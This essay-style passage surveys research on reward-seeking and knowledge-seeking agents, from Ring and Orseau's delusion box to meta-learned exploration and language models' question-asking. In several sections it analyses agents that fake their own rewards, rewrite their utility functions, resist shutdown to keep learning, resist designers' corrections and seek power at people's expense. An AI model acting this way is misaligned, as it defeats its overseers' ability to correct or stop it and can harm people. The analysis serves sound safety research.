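**Reward-seeking.** The reward is part of the observation, so the agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it gives the box a probability P of working and expects an average reward of r if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box once

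P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.6, this happens when P exceeds about 0.71. In one of Aslanides's simulations, a reward-seeking agent was searching a maze when a tile that would make all its observations maximally rewarding came within its six-step planning range. The agent went straight to the tile and afterwards had no reason to prefer one action over another.

A **goal-seeking** agent tries to receive certain observations, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching that goal. If the box can show those observations in two steps, while acting in the inner environment would take seven, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/32.

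A **prediction-seeking agent** gets 1 unit for each correct prediction. It makes about log₂(1/p) errors while learning to predict an environment with prior probability p, so it could make about 1,000 errors if p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. It makes far fewer errors learning that some kind of delusion box exists, and it can then make the box show a sequence it predicts perfectly.

Ring and Orseau use the Square agent as their knowledge-seeking agent. It prefers histories with low prior probability. Suppose all environments with a delusion box have a combined prior probability of one in a million, and the true environment has a probability of one in a trillion. Observations the agent writes itself using the box can at most show that the box exists, so the history's probability can't fall below one in a million. Observing the inner environment can reduce it towards one in a trillion, so the agent doesn't use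 the box all the time.

Ring and Orseau call these results statements with arguments, and give proofs only where they can. Their statement about the knowledge-seeker covers an agent that already knows its environment. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly eventually, but don't prove it. A learning agent would have a reason to try the box at least a few times to find out how it works.

Occasional use may also be harmless. If the agent programs the box to swap black and white, it can undo the swap internally and lose no information. The statement rules out only constant use that cuts the agent off from the inner environment.

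The argument also depends on the box having no source of randomness. If the box could show fair coin flips, each flip would halve the probability of the history, and 40 flips would bring that probability below one in a trillion. The Square agent could then do as well with the box as without it. The KL agent would have no incentive to use the box this way because it doesn't count coin flips as information, but Ring and Orseau's argument is about the Square agent.

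They conclude that only the knowledge-seeker behaves as designed. This is true of the four agents they compare, but other designs may also resist the box. According to *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games*, Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that an agent can avoid wireheading under conditions that include having some foreknowledge of its environment and using a utility function instead of a reward. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that a utility function can depend on the agent's own actions. A goal could then exclude success the agent has faked with the box.

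### When the environment can rewrite the agent

An agent that can't be harmed loses nothing by deluding itself. Ring and Orseau therefore place the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and change the code. For comparison, they add a survival agent, which gets 1 unit for each step on which its code is still the original.

The survival agent may stop exploring. If choosing action 0 deletes its code for one step, it eventually learns to avoid that action. If the environment later changed so that action 0 was safe, the agent would never find out.

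A reward-seeker with a delusion box acts exactly like the survival agent in a special case, where the only possible change to its code turns it into a simpleton, a program that always takes the same action and receives zero reward. The box gives the original agent the maximum reward at every step, so the agent can lose reward only by losing its code. The agent can also use the box to alter the reward without hiding its other observations, so it can still watch for threats.

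The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have a harder choice, because the box replaces the observations that would warn them of danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first find a safe place to use the box by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with others.

The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, since a simpleton can't choose informative actions. But Ring and Orseau argue that it is more than a survival agent, because staying intact isn't enough to give it knowledge. They make the argument with a simpler agent that gets 1 unit whenever its prediction is wrong. Survival is necessary for this agent to be surprised, but not sufficient.

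The argument shows that the two agents have different goals, but it doesn't show that the knowledge-seeker protects itself less. Suppose it expects to learn another 1,000 bits if it stays on, but there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off before it learns any of them. Preventing the shutdown is then worth 100 bits to it, and it will give up more to stay on when it has more left to learn.

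### The Simpleton Gambit

In the delusion box paper, the environment can change the agent's code by force. In the companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), the environment can read the code, but only the agent can change it. The environment offers the agent a bargain called the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, the agent gets more reward than it could get any other way, but must change itself so that it can only take one default action.

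An agent that maximizes reward accepts a genuine offer. Suppose it now earns 0.6 units per step and the offer would bring 1 unit per step forever. If the offer is false, the agent becomes a simpleton that earns nothing, so it should accept only if it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be genuine.

A knowledge-seeker doesn't value the reward, but the environment could offer it knowledge instead. If it doesn't discount the future and expects to learn 1,000 bits by acting, it would give up acting for 1,001 bits. No alternative could beat an honest offer to reveal everything about the environment. The knowledge-seeker is therefore harder to win over than the reward-seeker, because the environment has to provide real information, but it would still accept a large enough offer.

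### Judging the future by present goals

A delusion box changes what an agent observes, but an agent that can edit its own code might also change its goals. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that gets a reward for winning and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the program makes the change depends on how it evaluates the future.

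| Kind of agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Foresees how a change will affect its later actions | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Not necessarily | Seeks changes that make everything look good |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | Indifferent, so it may damage itself |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | Makes only changes that do no harm by its present utility |

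A hedonistic chess program changes its own utility function so that it rates every position as perfect. A realistic program doesn't, because its later self would then have no reason to play well and would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy continues to act optimally by its original utility function, even if it can rewrite its policy at every step.

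A hedonistic knowledge-seeker would also replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, and would then stop seeking knowledge. Ring and Orseau's argument that fake observations can't satisfy a wish for knowledge doesn't rule this out, because the agent changes its utility function rather than its observations.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows the effects of each change, and that these changes don't affect what it observes next. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its observations. Everitt and colleagues point out other drawbacks of realistic agents. If designers make a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they add extra exploration that lowers the agent's expected utility, the agent may remove it.

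### Forgetting in order to learn again

A knowledge-seeking agent might erase its memory on purpose, because forgetting a fact lets it earn an information reward for learning that fact again. Everitt and colleagues' proof covers changes to policies and utility functions but not to memory, although we can apply their condition to memory too. Suppose the agent has seen which of the eight symbols is in the drawer and can now erase this memory and look again.

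Everitt and colleagues define a knowledge-seeker's utility as 1 minus the probability of the whole history. The first look at the card divides this probability by eight. The second look adds no utility, because the card hasn't changed and what the agent sees therefore has a probability of 1. A realistic agent with this utility function would gain nothing by forgetting the card and would lose a fact it might need for planning. It might still erase the memory if this made no difference to anything else.

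The answer changes if utility is the sum of what the agent learns at each step, measured against its beliefs at the time. If erasing its memory and looking again takes two steps, the agent can gain 3 bits every two steps forever. It will do this whenever learning new facts would yield less than 1.5 bits per step on average.

Judging the future by its present utility function keeps an agent from replacing that function, but doesn't correct flaws in it. So it doesn't prevent the cycle, because the present function already rewards it.

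The result also depends on how the agent counts forgetting. If its utility is the fall in entropy, it loses 3 bits by forgetting the symbol and gains 3 by looking again. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cycle is worth −3 + 2.7 = −0.3, so the agent keeps its memory. If its utility is instead the KL divergence for every change in its beliefs, it can be rewarded for forgetting too. An agent that is 99% sure of the symbol would receive 5.27 bits for going back to considering all eight equally likely, and another 2.89 for becoming 99% sure again.

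A designer can remove the incentive by basing utility on a complete record that the agent can't change, or by rewarding only knowledge beyond the most the agent has ever had. Both need a record outside the agent's control. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) points out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it. The paper shows that an agent may then need to act at random to behave optimally in some environments.

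### Curiosity as a safety proposal

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the hardest of their four agents to deceive with false observations. Elon Musk made a related argument when he launched the company xAI in July 2023. He said that an AI maximally curious about the universe would be safe for people, because a universe with humanity in it is more interesting than one without.

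One advantage of the proposal is that an agent wanting to learn about a rainforest has a reason not to burn it down before studying it. People are complicated and keep producing new things to learn about, so a knowledge-seeker may have a reason to keep them around for a long time.

An agent whose only goal is knowledge has less reason to preserve a source of information as it learns from it. Once the agent has scanned every book in a library, it has nothing more to learn there, and the building might be more useful as a laboratory. The agent would also give up one source of information for a better one. If leaving a city alone would yield 1 million bits and using its materials to build a telescope would yield 2 million, the agent would build the telescope, because its utility function doesn't count the harm to the people who live there.

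Musk's argument gives a curious AI a reason to keep people in existence, but an agent whose only goal is knowledge has no reason to treat them well, even when they are its best available source of information. It could learn a lot from experiments that injure them, and it might learn more from people in distress than from people living quietly.

The KL agent avoids traps, but that doesn't help either, because a trap here means a situation in which the agent can't learn. An action that kills everyone in a town doesn't lead to a trap if the agent can keep learning afterwards.

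A knowledge-seeker also has reasons to gain power, because larger instruments, more energy and freedom from interference would all help it learn more. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a similar argument that AIXI's drive to maximize reward would arguably lead it to seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose.

Resistance to delusion could make a knowledge-seeker more dangerous. A reward-seeker with a delusion box might only collect its fake rewards, or it might also protect its code so that they continue. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar range of outcomes for a hedonistic agent that has rewritten its utility function. It may care only about surviving, or it may not care whether anyone shuts it down. A knowledge-seeker can't achieve its goal with fake observations, so it keeps acting in the real world as long as it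 has something to learn there.

Ring and Orseau's argument supports the narrower claim that an agent with this utility function tends to keep observing the real world. Whether that is good for anyone else depends on what the agent does to get its knowledge. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about self-modification, noting that protection against it helps little if the original utility function is bad. A designer could add a term for human welfare to the agent's utility function, but people's safety would then depend on that term and its weight, rather than on the agent's curiosity.

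## Whether agents trained only on task reward come to value information in itself

A knowledge-seeking agent values information for its own sake because its designer wrote that into its utility function. An agent trained only on task reward has no such term, but it could still learn to seek information whether or not the information is useful. If an agent practises the two-box game many times, and the perfect test always costs 1 unit, it could learn to pay for an observation whenever the VOI exceeds the price, or whenever it expects to gain at least half a bit. Both rules lead it to run the test every time, so they earn the same reward and training can't favour either. But an agent with the half-a-bit rule would also pay to open the drawer, even though the information inside isn't useful.

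### Training a policy to learn

In meta-reinforcement learning, a designer trains a policy with memory on many different tasks, so that it learns how to learn a new one. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, did this with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step:

1. The training program picks a task at random, such as a bandit problem with new arms.
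2. The network plays several episodes of that task. At each step it receives the latest observation, its own last action, the reward, and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended. Its memory carries over between episodes.
3. The program clears the memory and picks another task.
4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes of a task.

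The network receives no reward for gaining information. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the need to explore is implicit, because what the network finds out early can raise its reward in later episodes. In the earlier bandit problem, with a known arm that gives 0.6 and an unknown arm equally likely to give always 1 or always 0, a network that tries the unknown arm first earns an average of 7.7 units over ten pulls instead of 6. The training tasks serve as a prior, so this method approximates the best Bayes-adaptive plan without calculating it. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) puts both approaches in one class, "deliberate exploration".

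On bandit problems with 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² earned an average reward of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for an approximate version of the Gittins index and 76.7 for Thompson sampling. But with 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, less than the index's 463.7. A network of the same design matched the index when Duan and colleagues trained it to imitate the index's choices, so the shortfall came from the training method rather than the network's design.

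Duan and colleagues also tested RL² on random tasks with ten situations and five actions. With 10 episodes per task, it earned 156.2 units of reward, more than any of the hand-designed methods. The best of those, Kolter and Ng's bonus, earned 150.2. With 100 episodes, RL² fell slightly behind that bonus. They suggest that 10 episodes are too few to learn a whole task, and that RL² did well because it had learned to stop exploring sooner.

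Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared such networks with the best possible agents. They chose 10 prediction tasks and 4 two-armed bandit tasks for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal behaviour, and trained 10 networks on each task. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents.

Mikulik and colleagues also examined what the networks remember. For a coin, a Bayes-optimal agent needs to remember only the number of heads and tails. The researchers trained a second network to translate the first network's memory into these counts, and the translated memory led to nearly the same outputs. Translation in the other direction worked less well, and they suspect this is because the networks remember unnecessary details, such as whether heads came before tails.

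Mikulik and colleagues compared agents in the bandit tasks by the reward each earned, so a network that gave up much reward for useless information would have stood out. But the only useless information in a two-armed bandit is further evidence about an arm that no longer matters. They also note that their conclusion requires training to reach the best policy, which may not happen on harder tasks.

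### Removing what exploration needs

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed three conditions for exploration to develop without a bonus. Tasks must recur, so that early discoveries stay useful. The agent must remember earlier episodes. Training must credit actions for reward in later episodes. They fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters to estimate the value of each action, then removed the conditions one at a time.

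The tasks were a three-armed bandit and a small grid in which the agent had to reach a goal without falling into a hole. After each episode, the task changed with a fixed probability. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than it would have by acting at random, and 1 means it did as well as an agent that already knew the task.

| Average number of episodes before the task changes | Trained agent, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Trained agent, grid |
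|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.050 |

The agent's score also depended on how much of its history it could see. In the bandit, it scored 0.547 when it could see the last 64 tokens but −0.052 when it could see only 32. In the grid, where episodes are longer, it needed more history, scoring 0.670 with 1,024 tokens but only 0.120 with 256.

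Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without recurring tasks or memory. But they measure exploration by the reward the agent earns, which can't distinguish an agent that has stopped exploring from one that explores without benefit. If the arms change after every pull, no policy can beat random choice on average, so an agent that kept trying unfamiliar arms out of pure curiosity would still score about 0. An agent that forgets each result immediately would do no better, even if it kept seeking those results.

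The third condition was unnecessary in the bandit. Rentschler and Roberts trained an agent with a discount factor of zero across episodes, so that rewards from later episodes had no weight, and its score hardly changed. In the grid, the same change lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408.

The researchers suggest that the agent in the bandit task was doing something like Thompson sampling. On this account, its value estimates vary with the details of its history in a way that looks random, so it tries different arms while it has little evidence and varies its choices less as evidence accumulates. Its choices did become less varied with experience, but they acknowledge that they haven't established the mechanism. If they are right, this agent explores without valuing information either as a means or as an end, and what it learns is a by-product of its unsteady estimates.

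The grid results are weak evidence that the trained agents don't seek information indefinitely. They visited many squares in early episodes and later kept mostly to the paths that led to the goal. In some trials an agent found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring. We would expect this if the agents explored as a means to reward, although this was the kind of task they had trained on.

### When task reward discourages exploration

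Training on task reward can also leave an agent with too little interest in information, because of the deadlock that Liu and colleagues designed DREAM to avoid. The same bandit problem shows how little skill is missing. Suppose a network tries the unknown arm first, and on each of the nine later pulls it picks the better arm with probability f. Its expected total is

0.5 + 9 × (0.3 + 0.5f) = 3.2 + 4.5f

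This exceeds the 6 units from the known arm only if f is above about 0.62. An agent early in training that picks at random after its first pull has f = 0.5 and earns 5.45, so training teaches it to avoid the unknown arm. It then gets no practice at using what it discovers, so f may never rise.

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) found this trap in three kinds of task. One was a bandit in which the first arm always gave a reward of 0.5, while the other arms averaged 0 but some gave much more. Over 100 pulls, RL² earned an average total of 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling. In four of the five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the first arm and earned exactly 50. When the researchers lowered that arm's reward to 0, so that exploring no longer meant giving up a sure reward, RL² performed well.

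In another task, the agent moved through a grid with hidden rewards between −4 and 2. An unexplored reward averages −1, but a third of the rewards are positive, with an average of 1. Discovering a reward therefore adds about 1/3 of a unit on average to each later episode, so exploring is worthwhile only if the agent can return more than three times. RL² and VariBAD, which explicitly tracks the agent's beliefs about its task, both learned to stay almost still. HyperX, which adds a novelty bonus that fades during training, explored a little but failed to use what it found.

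Norman and Clune's solution, First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploiting policy tries to get the most reward from its next episode, given everything the exploring policy has seen. The exploring policy learns from one of its episodes only if the exploiting policy then beats its previous best. After training, the designer tests how many exploring episodes to run before switching to the exploiting policy. First-Explore earned 127.7 units in the bandit and 2.0 units in the dark grid, where it earned ten times as much as RL² or VariBAD.

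The exploring policy ignores its own reward and continues for the chosen number of episodes even if it finds the best option immediately. Norman and Clune warn that this could be dangerous outside a simulator. A robot cook trying a new recipe, for example, might make mistakes that endanger people.

### Tests on a trained agent

Training a new agent for each condition shows what exploration needs in order to develop. To find out whether an agent values information in itself, a researcher has to fix the weights of an agent that already explores and make information useless. Three tests would meet these requirements.

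A researcher could let an agent that has learned to play the two-box game give up some reward to open the drawer, which holds a symbol that is useless in the game. If the agent wants information only as a means, it should refuse to give up any reward. If it gives up as much as 0.6 units for the drawer's 3 bits, it behaves as though it had a bonus of 0.2 units per bit. The researcher could then reduce the number of possible symbols from eight to two. An agent that values bits should now give up at most 0.2 units, whereas an agent that simply likes opening drawers should give up as much as before.

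The perfect test can't improve an agent's decision if the agent pays for it after its choice of box is final.

An agent used to ten pulls could learn that it has only one left. If it then tried the unknown arm, that would suggest that it either values learning the result or hasn't adjusted to the change.

In all three tests, an agent may give up reward to learn a useless fact because it wrongly believes the fact is useful. If opening the drawer always helped during training, the agent can reasonably expect it to help again. The agent therefore needs enough experience to learn that the card is irrelevant. It should learn this through its memory, because further training would change its weights and could remove the habit that the researcher wants to detect. The researcher could also ask the agent to predict its reward with and without the fact. If it predicts no difference and still gives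 up reward to learn the fact, a mistaken belief is no longer a good explanation.

*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) came close to the test with a shortened horizon. It used the horizon task, which psychologists designed for people. A player chooses between two slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, so that the player sees either each machine twice or one machine once and the other three times. The player then makes either one or six free choices, and knows how many there will be. Choosing the less familiar machine on the first free choice can help later only if there are six.

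Binz and Schulz trained networks like RL² on this task, limiting the number of bits needed to describe each network. The networks chose the less familiar machine more often when six choices remained than at the shorter horizon. This difference was smaller in networks with tighter limits, which adjusted less to how useful the information would be. But training included both horizons, so the networks had earned less reward when they explored and the information was of no use. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a network would behave at a horizon that wasn't in its training.

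### Language models that search and ask

Experiments on language models partly test whether agents trained on task reward seek out useless facts. But these models also learn from a great deal of human writing, so any curiosity they show could come from that writing rather than from task reward.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces 43 planning tasks in which a simulated operator knows facts that the model lacks. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back at the depot by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but only the first deadline changes the best plan. The facts sound equally important, and optimization software determines which ones affect the best plan. The table shows the share of each kind that four models asked about before submitting their first plan.

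| Model | Facts that change the best plan | Similar facts that don't | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39% | 27% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36% | 31% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36% | 29% | 5.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 2% | 0% | 0.6 |

On 17 larger tasks, the first three models showed no clear preference for the useful facts. Without the missing facts, the four models' first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of all the tasks.

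The models' many questions about useless facts are weak evidence that they valued information in itself. To recognize a useless fact, a model has to work out how it would affect the plan, which is hard in a large task. Questions also carried no penalty, only a limit of 15 messages from the operator. A model that valued facts for their own sake should have used nearly all of these messages, yet the models averaged between 0.6 and 8.2 questions. Poor judgement about what to ask explains this pattern better than valuing information for its own sake.

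Some models search too much. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer, such as who won the football World Cup in 2030. With a search tool, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

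The researchers also varied how many searches the model o4-mini could make. Raising the limit beyond about seven searches did not improve its accuracy on answerable questions, but its accuracy on unanswerable ones kept falling and its computing costs kept growing.

Xie and colleagues note that training often rewards only the final answer, which encourages models to reason at length. If searches carry no penalty during training, an agent that cares only about task reward has no reason to avoid useless ones, and the habit of making them could persist when searches do carry a penalty. To test whether a model values the results of its searches, a researcher would have to penalize each search and make sure the model understood the penalty.

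Other agents seek too little information. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced agents' instructions with a meaningless placeholder and found that some agents noted that the task was missing but acted anyway, although they could have asked what it was.

### Keys, chests and evolved rewards

The evidence that training can turn a means into something like an end is better when the means is an object than when it is information. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a maze where only opening chests earned reward, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce during training, so picking up every key was a good policy. When the agents were then placed in mazes with more keys than chests, they kept collecting keys they had no use for.

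Information could work the same way. If every note an agent finds during training contains something useful, the agent may learn to read all notes. But keys aren't information, and collecting extra keys doesn't prove that the agents valued them. They may have learned to move towards anything that looked like a key, without representing how many they needed.

A training process can also produce an agent with an explicit reward for something other than the task. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto gave simulated agents different reward functions to learn from, and judged each function only by how much food the agents ate over their lifetimes. In one experiment, boxes contained no food until halfway through an agent's life. The most successful reward function still rewarded agents for opening boxes, because agents that had practised this were ready when the food appeared.

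*Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020) describes a search through a large space of small programs, each of which calculates an extra reward for an agent at every step. The search favours programs that help agents perform well over a long lifetime. The paper suggests that evolution may have found curiosity in the same way, as a mechanism that encourages useful exploration early in life.

In both cases, the search favors exploration only when it improves task performance, but the agent it produces receives reward for exploring. Selection for task performance can therefore create an agent that treats information as an end. This happened because each agent had a separate reward function that the search could adjust. An RL² network has no such function, though it might still learn a similar preference in its weights.

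### Animals and people who pay for useless information

Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, yet several species seek information they can't use. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) let thirsty monkeys choose whether to see a signal that revealed how much water they were about to get. Their choice didn't affect the amount, but the monkeys came to prefer the informative signal. In a later experiment by Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), monkeys gave up some water to learn the result of a gamble early.

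In *Suboptimal Choice Behavior by Pigeons*, Stagner and Zentall (2010) offered pigeons two options. One led to food 20% of the time, and a coloured light showed at once whether food was coming, which provided 0.72 bits of information. The other led to food 50% of the time, with lights that didn't indicate whether food was coming. The pigeons preferred the first option, even though it gave them less than half as much food.

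However, a pigeon may not value that information in itself. The light that always precedes food can become rewarding through conditioning, while the light that precedes nothing may do little to deter the bird. The pigeon would then be choosing the occasional very good news that food is coming. An agent that valued information in itself would also value a signal that no food is coming, since that signal resolves the uncertainty too.

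In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett et al., 2016), 80 participants could pay to learn the result of a lottery early, although knowing it couldn't change what they won. Many paid considerable amounts. A model that assumed people dislike prolonged uncertainty explained their choices well. On that account, the information still has a use, because it ends an unpleasant wait.

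The horizon task shows that people also respond to how useful information is. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, combined data from 1,392 people. Participants' preference for the less familiar machine, beyond what its past payments justified, was clearly larger with six choices left than with one. Any preference that remains with a single choice left can't improve later choices, so its size would measure curiosity.

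Preferring the less familiar option in a single-choice game would be an imperfect measure of valuing information in itself, because some people like or dislike unknown odds regardless of what they might learn. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* therefore treats the single-choice games as a baseline and studies only the change from one choice to six. This isolates exploration that serves later choices, but it also subtracts any curiosity present in the single-choice games. Tests on machines face the same problem. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), ordinary meta-training produces agents that are indifferent to unknown odds, but changes to the training can make them sensitive. *CogBench* (2024) includes the horizon task among its psychological experiments for language models, so researchers could use it to measure both the single-choice preference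 and the change from one choice to six.

*Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) measures curiosity more directly in a school choice experiment. It defines curiosity as the amount a participant will pay for information when the chance of admission is zero, which makes the information useless. The same design would work for a language model with a budget.

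People can pay for useless information and still buy too little useful information. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), participants judged job candidates and could buy signals about them for 5 cents each. They bought 2.3 signals on average, although an ideal Bayesian would always have bought at least 3. An agent that added a bonus for every bit to the VOI would never buy less than the ideal Bayesian. A single value for every bit therefore can't explain people who pay to hear a lottery result early but skip cheap, useful evidence.
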